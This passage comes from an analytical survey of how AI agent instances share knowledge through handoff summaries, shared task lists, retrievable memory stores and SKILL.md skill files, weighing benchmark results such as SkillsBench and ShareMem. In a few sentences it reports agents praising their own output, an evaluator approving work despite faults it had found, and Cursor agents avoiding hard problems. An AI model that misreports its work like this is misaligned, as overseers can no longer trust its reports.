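|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At an early handoff, the summary gives no benefit beyond the files. At a late one it adds about 14 points, presumably because there are more decisions and rejected ideas to know about. In web search tasks, by contrast, where the findings existed only in the context, success with a summary fell from 52.9% at the early handoff to 34.6% at the late one.

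The limit on actions makes these losses look worse than they would be in ordinary use, because an agent that repeats a few steps soon runs out of actions. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found more repeated work where the summary had omitted something critical. With hours to spare, as in the runs by Salle and colleagues, the same omission might only slow the agent down. Extra time helps less when a summary presents a guess as a settled fact, since the agent may stop and submit the wrong answer.

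Tests can catch that kind of error, provided the instance that did the work isn't the only one judging it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output, so its March 2026 system uses a separate evaluator to check the work. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree in a shared file on what counts as finished, and one stage had 27 such criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would. In one comparison, which Anthropic ran and reported itself, the task was to build a tool for making video games. A single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. Anthropic also had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times, because at first it would find real faults and then approve the work anyway.

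### Instances working at the same time

Parallel instances need current information about each other's work, because they can't wait for another instance to finish and write a note. The simplest way to provide it is a shared task list, in which each instance claims a task and marks it when done.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had large numbers of agents share a task list. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), the company's own account, describes how each agent had to lock the list before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents write to the list without a lock, as long as it hadn't changed since they last read it. This was more robust, but with no one in charge, the agents made small, safe changes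 and avoided the hard problems.

Dividing the agents into planners and workers worked better. Planners study the code and create tasks, and workers complete one task each without talking to other workers. A judge decides after each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Hundreds of agents ran this way for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, which Willison (2026) identifies as FastRender in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Another project ran for more than three weeks. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post, reports that giving agents separate roles improved coordination but revealed synchronization problems, and that Cursor's final design runs thousands of agents under a root planner that delegates to further planners. These figures are Cursor's own, and Lin gives no comparison with a smaller team.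 The amount of code is also a poor measure of how well the browser works.

A message board lets instances share findings as well as tasks, but the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of instances. If each of n instances posts one message and reads all the others, they read n(n − 1) messages in total, which is 380 for twenty instances and 999,000 for a thousand. At 100 tokens a message, each of the thousand would use about 100,000 tokens of its context to read one round of messages.

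Workers that don't communicate avoid this overhead, but a worker's discovery then reaches the others only if it shows up in the code or in a planner's next task. Discoveries can also be lost after a task ends. Once the instalment feature is finished, nobody has a reason to reopen its handoff notes, although the fact about the export would help the next instance that works on payments. Somebody has to copy that fact into the memory file or a store that outlasts the task.

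## Shared stores searched for past experience

The fact about the billing program's accounting export can go into a shared store, where an entry takes up context only when a search returns it. Such a store can hold many thousands of entries, but an instance may never find the one it needs. GitHub has deployed one for its coding agents, but the experiments below all used research systems.

### One lesson from writer to reader

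When the instalment task ends, its trajectory may contain hundreds of actions, nearly all of them useless to other agents. The harness prompts the model for anything that would help with other tasks, and the model writes: "The accounting export rejects an invoice if any instalment but the last differs. Put odd cents on the last one."

The model then labels the entry's scope, and "Billing program, accounting export" is about right. "All projects" would be too broad, since other programs have other exports, but the label should cover more than the instalments page because anything that splits an invoice will run into the same problem. The harness saves the text with its label, author and date.

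Weeks later, another instance receives the task "Let customers pay for a yearly subscription in monthly parts." The harness turns the task into a query, ranks the entries in the store against it and copies the top few into the context. The instance reads the lesson, recognizes that monthly parts are instalments, and puts the odd cent on the last one. This worked only because the model picked the right lesson out of a long trajectory and the search ranked it near the top.

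### Why a similar entry can be the wrong one

The new task and the stored lesson have hardly a word in common, so a search for matching words would probably miss it. Many stores compare *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small separate model computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. To compare two lists, a and b, the search program usually takes their *cosine similarity*:

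cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only three and the new task's embedding was (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Entry in the store | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the task |
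|---|---|---|
| When a customer splits a payment between two cards, charge the odd cent to the first card. | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| The accounting export rejects an invoice if any instalment but the last differs. | (1, 2, 2) | 11 / (5 × 3) = 0.73 |
| Start the database before you run the tests. | (2, −1, 2) | 2 / (5 × 3) = 0.13 |

If the harness returns only the top entry, the instance gets the advice about cards. That advice is correct for cards, but if the instance applies it to instalments, it puts the odd cent first and the export rejects the invoice. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether the advice in one is valid in the situation the other describes.

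Returning two entries would help here, but it would lengthen the context and leave the instance with a contradiction to resolve. Searching by scope first would also help, but only if something in the task shows that the accounting export is involved, and the description doesn't mention it.

An instance may need to search more than once, because it may discover what it needs to look up only halfway through its work. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent can search at any step, using a query that combines the task description, the last five steps and what the agent currently sees. The store holds earlier runs in five-step pieces, each filed under the situation just before it. A successful search therefore returns what another agent did next in a similar position.

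### What an entry can contain

A store can hold anything from complete records to single facts. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, describes how agent memory has developed from stored records towards abstract rules and reusable units. The instalment task could produce any of the following.

| Kind of entry | Example | Cost of writing it | Cost of relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | All the actions and results of the task | Almost none | Long, and full of details about one case |
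| Workflow | Split the amount, put the remainder last, run the export, then write the emails | A model has to work out which steps mattered | Misleading when the next task needs a different order |
| Distilled lesson | Only the last instalment may differ | A model has to find the cause and generalize correctly | The evidence is gone, so the reader can't check it |
| Fact | Another team owns the export's code | Little | Wrong as soon as the code changes hands |

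Results differ on which format is best. In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that have to search the web and use tools. It answered 61.2% correctly with structured entries and 58.2% with raw logs, a difference of five questions. Without searching the store, the same system reached 57.6%, so the raw logs added only one correct answer. Kim and colleagues did well with raw trajectories, but they cut them into short pieces and used settings where a few standard actions recur constantly. Rewriting trajectories into lessons can also lose information, sometimes enough to make the store less useful than the original records.

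### What sharing adds to an agent's own memory

To isolate the effect of sharing, an experimenter needs to score an agent on the same tasks with no memory, with its own past experience, and with other agents' experience as well. The difference between the last two scores is the effect of sharing. Comparing shared memory with no memory also counts whatever the agent would have learned from its own past.

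All three scores are available for three systems from September and October 2026. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system for agents that serve different users. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) pools the experience of agents with different task histories, and *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools the experience of agents that have worked in different environments. Within each test in the table, all the readers ran on the same model, like the members of Bostrom's copy clan.

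| Study, test and model | No memory | Own memory | Own and shared memory | Added by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, web navigation, Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% | +4.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, personal services, Qwen 3.6-27B | 7.0% | 26.9% | 29.1% | +2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, coding to a user's rules, Qwen 3.6-27B | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | +2.9 |
| Li and colleagues, GAIA questions, GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.2% | 46.8% | 52.2% | +5.3 |
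| Liao and colleagues, household tasks in new rooms, Qwen3-32B | 79.7% | 89.6% | 97.9% | +8.2 |

Sharing adds something in every row, but the conditions of each test affect how much the figure is worth.

In ShareMem, each user's agent turns its sessions into short descriptions of how to do a task, and a second step merges these into a shared pool. Users' preferences stay private. For example, a shared entry can include an instruction to look up the current user's variable-naming preference, but it omits the preference of the user whose agent wrote the entry. For a new task, the agent gets five entries selected from its own and the shared pool, with priority given to those from the same website or type of service.

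For the web navigation test, Hu and colleagues divided the Mind2Web benchmark among 20 simulated users. The score is the share of steps at which the agent picks the right element on a recorded page and performs the right action on it. They gave all the practice material for a website to one user and the test tasks for that website to another, so no agent had its own experience with the site it was tested on. They then redistributed the same material. Sharing raised the score by 1.3 points when the agents' own experience covered about half of the sites, but lowered it by 0.1 points when that experience covered 99%.

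On this evidence, shared memory makes up for experience an agent lacks but adds almost nothing to what it already has. It should therefore help most when an instance is new or working on an unfamiliar project. A company whose agents all do the same work would probably gain little from pooling their memories once each agent had its own.

The other two ShareMem tests depend heavily on knowing the user. In the personal services test, which has 771 tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, access to the user's preferences raised success from 7.0% to 26.9%. The agent's own experience then added nothing, and other agents' experience added 2.2 percentage points. Across four models, sharing added between 1.3 and 2.5 points in the personal services test and between 0.2 and 2.9 points in the coding test.

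XferAgent's result on GAIA looks larger but is much less certain. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 145 of 301 questions without memory, 141 with its own experience, 153 with shared experience alone and 157 with both. These scores contradict Li and colleagues' statement that an agent's own experience contributes more than shared experience. Removing the shared part lowers the score by 16 questions, and removing the agent's own part lowers it by four.

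Chance could explain much of this. Li and colleagues also varied two settings that turned out not to change which entries the agents received, and accuracy on 45 questions still fell by 7 to 11 points. On 301 questions, random variation should be about two and a half times smaller, or roughly three to four points, which is about as large as XferAgent's whole advantage over no memory.

MemCo reports the largest effect. Liao and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as putting a clean cloth on a countertop. Four agents each gathered experience in their own part of the game. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents in rooms they had never seen. An agent's own memory holds details such as where a basin was in some other room. The shared store contains general procedures that apply in any room, such as cleaning an object before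 putting it away. Shared memory alone reached 97.1%, and the agents' own memories added less than a point.

MemCo's comparison, however, changes two things at once. The shared entries come from other agents, and they are more abstract because the system removes the names of particular rooms and objects before sharing them. An agent might achieve some of the same improvement by rewriting only its own records in this general form. XferAgent has the same problem because it removes task-specific details from shared entries but keeps them in local ones. ShareMem abstracts both by the same rules, so its smaller figures are the better estimate of what other agents' experience contributes.

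### Larger and more mixed populations

Agents in a real organization may run on several models, and Kim and colleagues ran the best test of that case. They named their system after transactive memory, a psychological term for how group members rely on one another to remember different things. Agents based on 34 models read from one store of successful runs. Averaged across the models, success on ALFWorld rose from 47.1% without the store to 55.1% with a plain similarity search. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, it rose from 18.2% to 20.5%, a gain of two tasks out of 88.

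These comparisons are with agents that had no memory at all, so they don't show how much each agent could have gained from storing only its own runs. For the agents whose costs Kim and colleagues measured directly, tokens per solved task fell by between 11% and 34%. The agents had to read the retrieved text, but they still used fewer tokens because they wasted fewer steps.

Three models had written 98.6% of the ALFWorld store before the other 31 began to contribute. Those 31 wrote the remaining 1.4%, but their pieces made up 32% of what searches returned, so a small contribution from a different kind of agent can be useful. Readers benefited from both weaker and stronger writers, and the link between a writer's ability and the benefit to readers was not statistically significant.

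More entries generally helped. On ALFWorld, success rose steadily as the store grew from a tenth of its full size to the whole. On WebArena, success fell at half size and then recovered, perhaps because a medium-sized store has many plausible entries but too few good ones. Entries from other kinds of task were also useful. With only those available, agents on ALFWorld succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.6% when they could search the whole store. Both figures are for the version with the improved ranking described below.

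XferAgent reports a smaller test with two harnesses, SmolAgents and OWL. As the group grew from two agents to four and then eight, average accuracy on 60 GAIA questions rose from 40.4% to 47.2% and then 55.0%. But each agent added experience from another 20 practice questions, so the store also grew fourfold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of more agents from that of more experience. A single agent that had worked through 160 practice questions might have done as well.

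Agent KB was an earlier attempt to share experience across frameworks. Tang and colleagues filled its store with entries derived from other benchmarks. The agent attempts a question, two helper agents search the store and comment on the attempt, and the agent tries again. GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.2% to 61.2%. The system still reached 57.6% with the search switched off, so at most about 3.6 of the six points come from stored experience, and the rest presumably comes from the second try.

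Tang and colleagues also counted the questions on which the outcome changed. The system solved 25 of the 74 questions that GPT-4.1 had failed, a gain rate of 34%, but failed 15 of the 91 that GPT-4.1 had solved, a regression rate of 16%. At those rates, a model that already answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly would do better without the system. Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

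### Ranking by usefulness instead of similarity

Kim and colleagues improved their system further by changing how it chose among the entries. During practice tasks, they stopped an agent partway, let it continue with a retrieved entry, and compared the result with the same agent's run without retrieval. For ALFWorld, this gave them 3,550 examples of how much an entry had helped or hurt. They trained a small ranking program on these examples, using 44 features such as the entry's length and the benchmark scores of the model that wrote it. Similarity search found the 20 closest entries, and the program picked one. Success on ALFWorld rose from 55.1% to 64.3% with the best of three ranking programs, a slightly larger gain than the store itself had produced. On WebArena, with only 290 training examples, none of the programs raised the success rate.

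XferAgent does something similar without a trained program. It tallies how tasks turned out when a given entry was in the context, and favours entries with good records among other agents. When Li and colleagues removed this, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.2%, the same as without memory. A good record is weak evidence that an entry helps, since the entry may have been in the context on easy tasks, but the record is at least based on results.

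MemCo checks whether an entry suits the room's current state, the stage of the task and the goal. An entry about putting a cloth away doesn't fit while the cloth is still dirty, even if its text is very similar to the task. Replacing these checks with cosine similarity or keyword search lowered success in both familiar and new rooms. When the researchers always gave the agent five of its own entries and five shared ones, success in new rooms fell by 16 points, to about 82%. That is barely above the 79.7% the model achieves without memory, even though the agent had more stored experience in its context than in the full system.

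A store can also be selective about what it accepts. MemCo admits a procedure only if enough separate episodes support it. For a procedure with s supporting episodes and none against, its score is

s / (s + 2.7)

and the threshold is 0.35. One success gives 0.27, which isn't enough, and two give 0.43, which is. Compared with a rule that looked only at the proportion of successes, this cut the store from 736 records to 426 and raised success by one to two points.

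ShareMem's coding test supports the same conclusion. A version that only added entries ended each of three runs with between 462 and 493 of them, while the normal version, which also revises and deletes, ended with 40, 17 and 1. The normal version scored higher every time, by between one and seven points. Hu and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates in the larger pool competed for the five available places. The normal version's higher score with only one entry also suggests that this test contained little worth sharing.

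### Where other agents' experience hurts

Other users' preferences are the clearest case of shared entries that can hurt performance. Hu and colleagues tested a version of ShareMem that showed agents everyone's preferences, labelled by owner, but still reserved seven of the ten retrieved entries for the agent's own user. In the coding test, Gemma 4-26B scored 56.9 with only its own user's preferences and 50.0 with this version, even though this version also gave it everyone's experience. The agents sometimes applied another person's preference despite the label and an explicit instruction not to, so labelling preferences works less well than withholding them from other users' agents. Without the reservation, fewer than two of the ten entries came from the agent's own user, because many other users had said something more similar to the query.

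The quality of the source also matters more once agents share. The practice material in the web navigation test consisted of human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with agents' own attempts at the same tasks, the score fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. That difference cancels the whole 4.1-point advantage of sharing shown in the table. On that test, at least, sharing helped by passing on human skill, and agents' own experience was too unreliable to be worth sharing. The personal services test is more encouraging because its shared entries came from agents' own runs, though only from fully successful ones.

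Weak agents can mislead each other in the same way. In *CoMIC*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The agents sent their runs to a stronger model, which turned them into guidance for the whole group. Agents with this shared guidance completed 32.2% of subgoals in a block-stacking puzzle, compared with 6.7% for agents that kept to their own memory, but they did worse in three of the other four tests. On Jericho, a set of text adventures, the share fell from 8.9% to 6.3%, then rose to 11.6% when an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo joined the group. Each test had only 10 or 20 tasks, so small changes like these could easily be chance. The results also seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a writer's ability hardly matters. This is probably because Kim and colleagues stored only successful runs, whereas the Mistral agents rarely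 succeeded, so their guidance came mostly from failures.

Shared memory can also fail to help a stronger model. Li and colleagues tested five rival memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, and all five scored below the same model without memory. One of them, Agent KB, scored 46.5%, compared with 48.2% without memory, although it had raised GPT-4.1's score by six points in its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues had adapted the rival systems themselves and had an interest in the result, so their test wasn't neutral either. Most of the figures in this section come from benchmarks run by the people who built the system, who also choose how to present the results. Liao and colleagues report that MemCo improved one model's success rate in new rooms by 43.47%, which is a rise of 25 points, from 57.7% to 82.8%. Tang and colleagues report a gain of 18.8 points, but this compares three attempts with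 Agent KB to one attempt without it. With three attempts in both cases, the gain is 5.5 points.

Admitting only successful runs keeps out much of the bad advice, but it also slows the growth of the store. Hu and colleagues tested this with agents that began with empty memories and learned from their own attempts at web tasks. When a run needed nearly all of its steps to be right to be saved, rather than half, agents with only their own memory scored about 2.6 points lower because they had too little to read. When agents shared memories, the score changed less and was highest at a threshold between those two.

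## What skills contain and how much they help

Most entries in a shared store are short, but a skill contains a whole procedure, such as how to fill in a Word template or estimate flood risk, along with any programs and documents it needs. The agent also chooses which skills to open from a list, instead of relying on a search program.

### The folder and how an agent loads it

Every skill folder has a file called SKILL.md. It starts with a short header that names the skill and describes its purpose, followed by plain-text instructions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, templates, and reference documents that are too long for the main file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 767,430 published skills and found that about 60% consisted of a single file. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words.

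*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how loading skills in stages keeps the context small. At first, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one seems to fit the task, the agent reads its instructions. It opens the supporting files only when it needs them.

*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to write a job offer by replacing the placeholders in a Word template with an employee's details. Word stores a paragraph as a series of fragments, and a placeholder may be split across two of them. An agent without the docx-template-fill skill searched one fragment at a time, never found a match, and delivered a letter with the placeholders still in it. An agent with the skill succeeded. In the table, the name and the advice come from that skill,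 while the description and the script are invented.

| Stage | What the agent reads | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | Name and description | docx-template-fill: use when a task involves placeholders in a Word document |
| The agent opens the skill | Instructions | Word often splits a placeholder. Join the paragraph's text before searching it. |
| The agent does the work | Supporting files, if needed | A script that joins the text and replaces the placeholders |

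Suppose a library has 100 skills, each with a 50-token description and instructions of the median length, 1,200 tokens. Loading everything would take 100 × (50 + 1,200) = 125,000 tokens. Loading all the descriptions and one set of instructions takes 100 × 50 + 1,200 = 6,200 tokens, about a twentieth as much. But the agent then has to recognize the right skill from its description, which is easy when the task mentions a Word template and harder when the connection is hidden, as with the billing program's accounting export.

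*SoK*, a survey (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy (what to do at each step), T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. In a skill folder, the description serves as C, the instructions and scripts make up π, and the name is part of R. T exists only if the author writes down what a finished job looks like. Under this definition, a skill differs from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a plan, which serves one task. It also differs from most entries in a memory store because it describes how to act rather than what happened.

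### From Minecraft programs to text files

Skill libraries are older than the skill format. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built its own library entirely from practice, storing skills as programs it could reuse later. According to Jiang and colleagues, one part of the system proposed harder and harder tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for the library. The agent checked its own work.

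Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format in October 2025, and other companies' harnesses can now read it. Anyone who can write a page of instructions can write a skill, and nobody has to test it first. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills in 2026, including some duplicates. A skill in this format may contain lessons from a specialist's or an agent's experience, or a model's guess at what those lessons would be.

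### The SkillsBench results

SkillsBench measures how much good skills help. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept 87 across eight fields. They estimate that most would take a specialist one to four hours and that 28 would take longer. An automatic test checks whether the agent succeeded. Each task comes with one or more skills, which must be useful for a class of tasks and must not contain the answer to the task at hand. The task description never mentions the skills, so the agent has to notice that one applies.

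Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. Average success rose from 33.9% without the skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. The table shows some of the combinations. OpenHands is an open-source harness that works with many companies' models.

| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Change, in points |
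|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 |
| Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 |

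The harness matters as well as the model. Opus 4.7 gained 18 points in Claude Code and only 11 in OpenHands.

With constant gain and regression rates, better models would gain fewer points from skills, but that doesn't happen here. Across the 18 combinations, there is practically no correlation between the success rate without skills and the number of points gained. Stronger models have fewer failures left to rescue, but they rescue a larger share of them. Li and colleagues measure this with the normalized gain, where p is the success rate:

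g = (p with skills − p without) / (1 − p without)

It is 37% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which may be too weak to carry out many of the procedures it reads. All of these models predate the GPT-6 series and Sonnet 5.5, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

The gains also vary by field.

| Field | Change, in points | No skills | Curated skills | Number of tasks |
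|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

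Li and colleagues think that skills help most where the models' training covered little of the specialized procedure. In one task, the agent must find which river gauges recorded floods. Without skills, agents improvised their statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. Success rose to 68.5% when they had a skill that named the probability distribution American hydrologists use as standard and the functions for fitting it.

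A few tasks of this kind account for much of the average. The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and contribute 7.7 of the overall 16.6 points. The other 77 tasks improved by about 10 points on average.

The benchmark also favours skills by design. Contributors had to submit tasks that are much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues chose skills from the best quarter of those available. Their quality scores averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. Agents also had the right skills available from the start, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the gains shrink when agents have to search a large collection for skills.

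An independent rerun also found that skills help, but it suggests a smaller effect. Cheng and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on the same 87 tasks. All nine combinations improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, with an average of 12.8. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in the original test, even though the rerun explicitly told agents to use the skills.

### Where skills hurt, and why short ones may be better

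Agents succeeded less often with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54. Chance could produce drops of that size, and the benchmark gives little evidence that any skill is harmful for agents in general.

Particular agents can do much worse with a skill, though. One of the two tasks with the largest drop is to schedule exams. Its skills recommend integer programming, a demanding optimization method, although agents may use simpler ones. In the rerun by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved this task in all three attempts without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the recommended method in one run, switched to a simpler one and passed. The same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks, but some of that variation is noise because there were only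 three runs per combination.

Li and colleagues found similar problems when they read the trajectories of other tasks where performance fell. Agents followed a complicated procedure when a simpler one would have worked, abandoned an approach that had been working better, or struggled with software they couldn't debug. They recommend that skill writers specify when a skill does not apply and include a simpler fallback method.

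Short, focused skills were also associated with larger gains. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Tasks whose SKILL.md text was of median length or shorter gained about 20 points, those with longer text gained 14.5, and the five with the longest text gained 0.7.

But these figures compare different tasks, and a task that needs six skills may be harder to help with. A better test would give the agent a short and a long version of the same skill. Still, the advice that Li and colleagues draw from their ten best cases seems sound. In those skills, as in memory files, the useful content is what the agent could not have worked out: working scripts with sensible default settings, the right data source, and exact file formats.

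### Skills that agents wrote before attempting the task

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could write its own skills in advance, which would remove the need for a specialist to write them. They used three agents. In each case, one instance read the task, looked around its environment and wrote skills for that type of task, using Anthropic's skill about writing skills as a guide. It was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh instance then attempted the task with only the new skills.

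| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. After reading a dozen trajectories, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to three causes.

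Agents often ignored the skills. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or even mentioned them.

Writing the skills could also use up the session. In Claude Code, both instances shared an environment within one trial, and in one case writing the skills took up so much of the trial that the second instance delivered nothing.

Some skills presented false information as fact. One listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both instances that used the skill ran the script without question and reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill includes a warning against this conversion.

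These causes don't fully explain the losses. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as an agent without one, so unopened skills could explain a missing benefit but hardly an 11-point loss. The shared environment was a problem only in Claude Code, which lost the least. The 3D scan example is less clear-cut because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well. Twelve trajectories, chosen because their results were extreme, are too few to show how common these causes were.

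Other experiments found that such skills make little difference. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) put model-written skills directly into the prompt so that the agents couldn't overlook them. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the skills had no significant effect. Gautam and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on 77 tasks from an earlier version of SkillsBench. The model scored 24.9% without skills, 25.8% with skills it had written itself, and 46.0% with human-written skills. These figures aren't comparable with those above. The way the main SkillsBench test was run may explain much of the loss it found, but experiments have repeatedly found no clear benefit from model-written skills.

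A model that writes a skill without having tried the task can write down little beyond what its weights already allow it to produce, so another instance with the same weights could have produced the same advice.

### The spreadsheet result

SkillAxe (Gautam et al.) seems to contradict all this. On 50 spreadsheet tasks, an Excel agent based on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16% of the time without skills and 52% of the time with a library of 22 skills that a model had written and then refined. The paper presents the library as learning from past runs. The agent works through training tasks, a model compares its results with and without each skill, and the skills improve.

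But Gautam and colleagues also tested a second library, and its results undermine that explanation. To build it, a model read the descriptions of 200 training tasks one by one and decided after each whether to write a new skill. The agent didn't attempt any of the tasks, and nobody refined the resulting 69 skills. This library also raised success to 52%, and it turned the same 18 failures into successes. Refinement made the library smaller and got agents to open its skills more often, but it didn't help them solve any more tasks.

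The skills' instructions may not have produced the rise. Agents opened a skill from the unrefined library in only 20% of queries. If that rate applies to the 50 test tasks, they opened one in about 10 of them, so they solved at least 8 of the 18 rescued tasks without reading any instructions. The list of skill names and descriptions may have helped enough on its own, or the runs may have differed in some other way. The selection of tasks is another weakness. The 50 tasks are those on which every version of the agent completed a run, and the paper gives the size of the original test set as 50 in one place and 200 in another.

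Reminders may be unusually helpful for spreadsheet tasks. According to Gautam and colleagues, agents often write a formula without triggering the recalculation that fills in its result, or paste a macro into a cell as text. A model may well have the knowledge to avoid these mistakes and still repeat them across tasks, so one line of advice could fix many tasks at once without adding any new information.

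### Whether practice and feedback explain the difference

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that do come from practice. Six models attempted training tasks in five fields, including household tasks, software repair and spreadsheets. Five models then wrote skills from the records of successes and failures, and each of the six attempted new tasks with the skills drawn from its own runs. Across the five fields, performance improved in 75% of the 150 pairings of writer and user and got worse in 25%. The average gain was about 2.3 points overall and 3.6 on spreadsheets, where averages for individual models ranged from 1.5 to 9.7.

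| Skills | Practice before writing | Feedback | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, written by three agents | None | None | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| SkillAxe, 69 unrefined skills | None | None | +36 |
| SkillAxe, 22 refined skills | Runs on training tasks | A model's assessment of the runs | +36 |
| Huang and colleagues, five fields | The user's own runs | Which runs had succeeded | +2.3 on average |

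Practice and feedback don't explain the gap between SkillsBench and SkillAxe, since the best and the worst results both include skills written without either. In a direct comparison in *SkillLearnBench* (2026), skills that a model wrote in one attempt did almost as well as skills it had revised using its own feedback. Feedback from a teacher produced worse skills, which agents also ignored most often. Agents in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) scored 75% to 85% with skills they had created themselves, but this doesn't show whether practice and feedback help, because the score counts only the tasks that each agent's own skills covered, which may well have been the easier ones.

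What happens in practice still affects how useful a skill is. When Huang and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures in the records, skills based only on failures were consistently the worst. Models also have trouble telling which lessons are worth keeping. When GPT-5.4 read pairs of skills and had to pick the one that helped more, it was right 46% of the time, no better than chance. When the two skills differed by five points or more, it picked the more helpful one only 16% of the time.

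The more useful skills explained how a particular failure arises, gave a specific remedy and listed actions to avoid. Given these criteria, GPT-5.4 identified the more useful skill in 74% of pairs, but the criteria came from those same pairs. More convincingly, giving the criteria to the models that wrote the skills raised later success by another 1.5 points on average and improved it in all nine cases tested.

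### Whose knowledge a skill passes on

The large gains in SkillsBench come mainly from human expertise. Contributors took the skills from public collections or their own professional experience. Hydrologists, for example, settled on their flood distribution long before agents used it. A model may have drafted some of the skills' text, because the benchmark checks the task descriptions, but not the skills, for human authorship. People still selected the skills and reviewed them for correctness.

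This kind of sharing is still valuable to a company, because a specialist writes a page once and any number of instances can use it the same day. No training course for human employees could match that. But it differs from what Hinton and Bostrom described, where the copies learn from one another.

Huang and colleagues extracted skills from agents' runs. One skill, based on GPT-5.4's practice with spreadsheets, raised the scores of all six models that used it by 1.8 to 9.5 points. An agent's experience can therefore help agents that never had it, even when they run on other models. On the tasks in *SkillLearnBench*, though, none of the four methods by which models wrote skills came close to the success rate with human-written ones.

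## Finding the right skill in a large library

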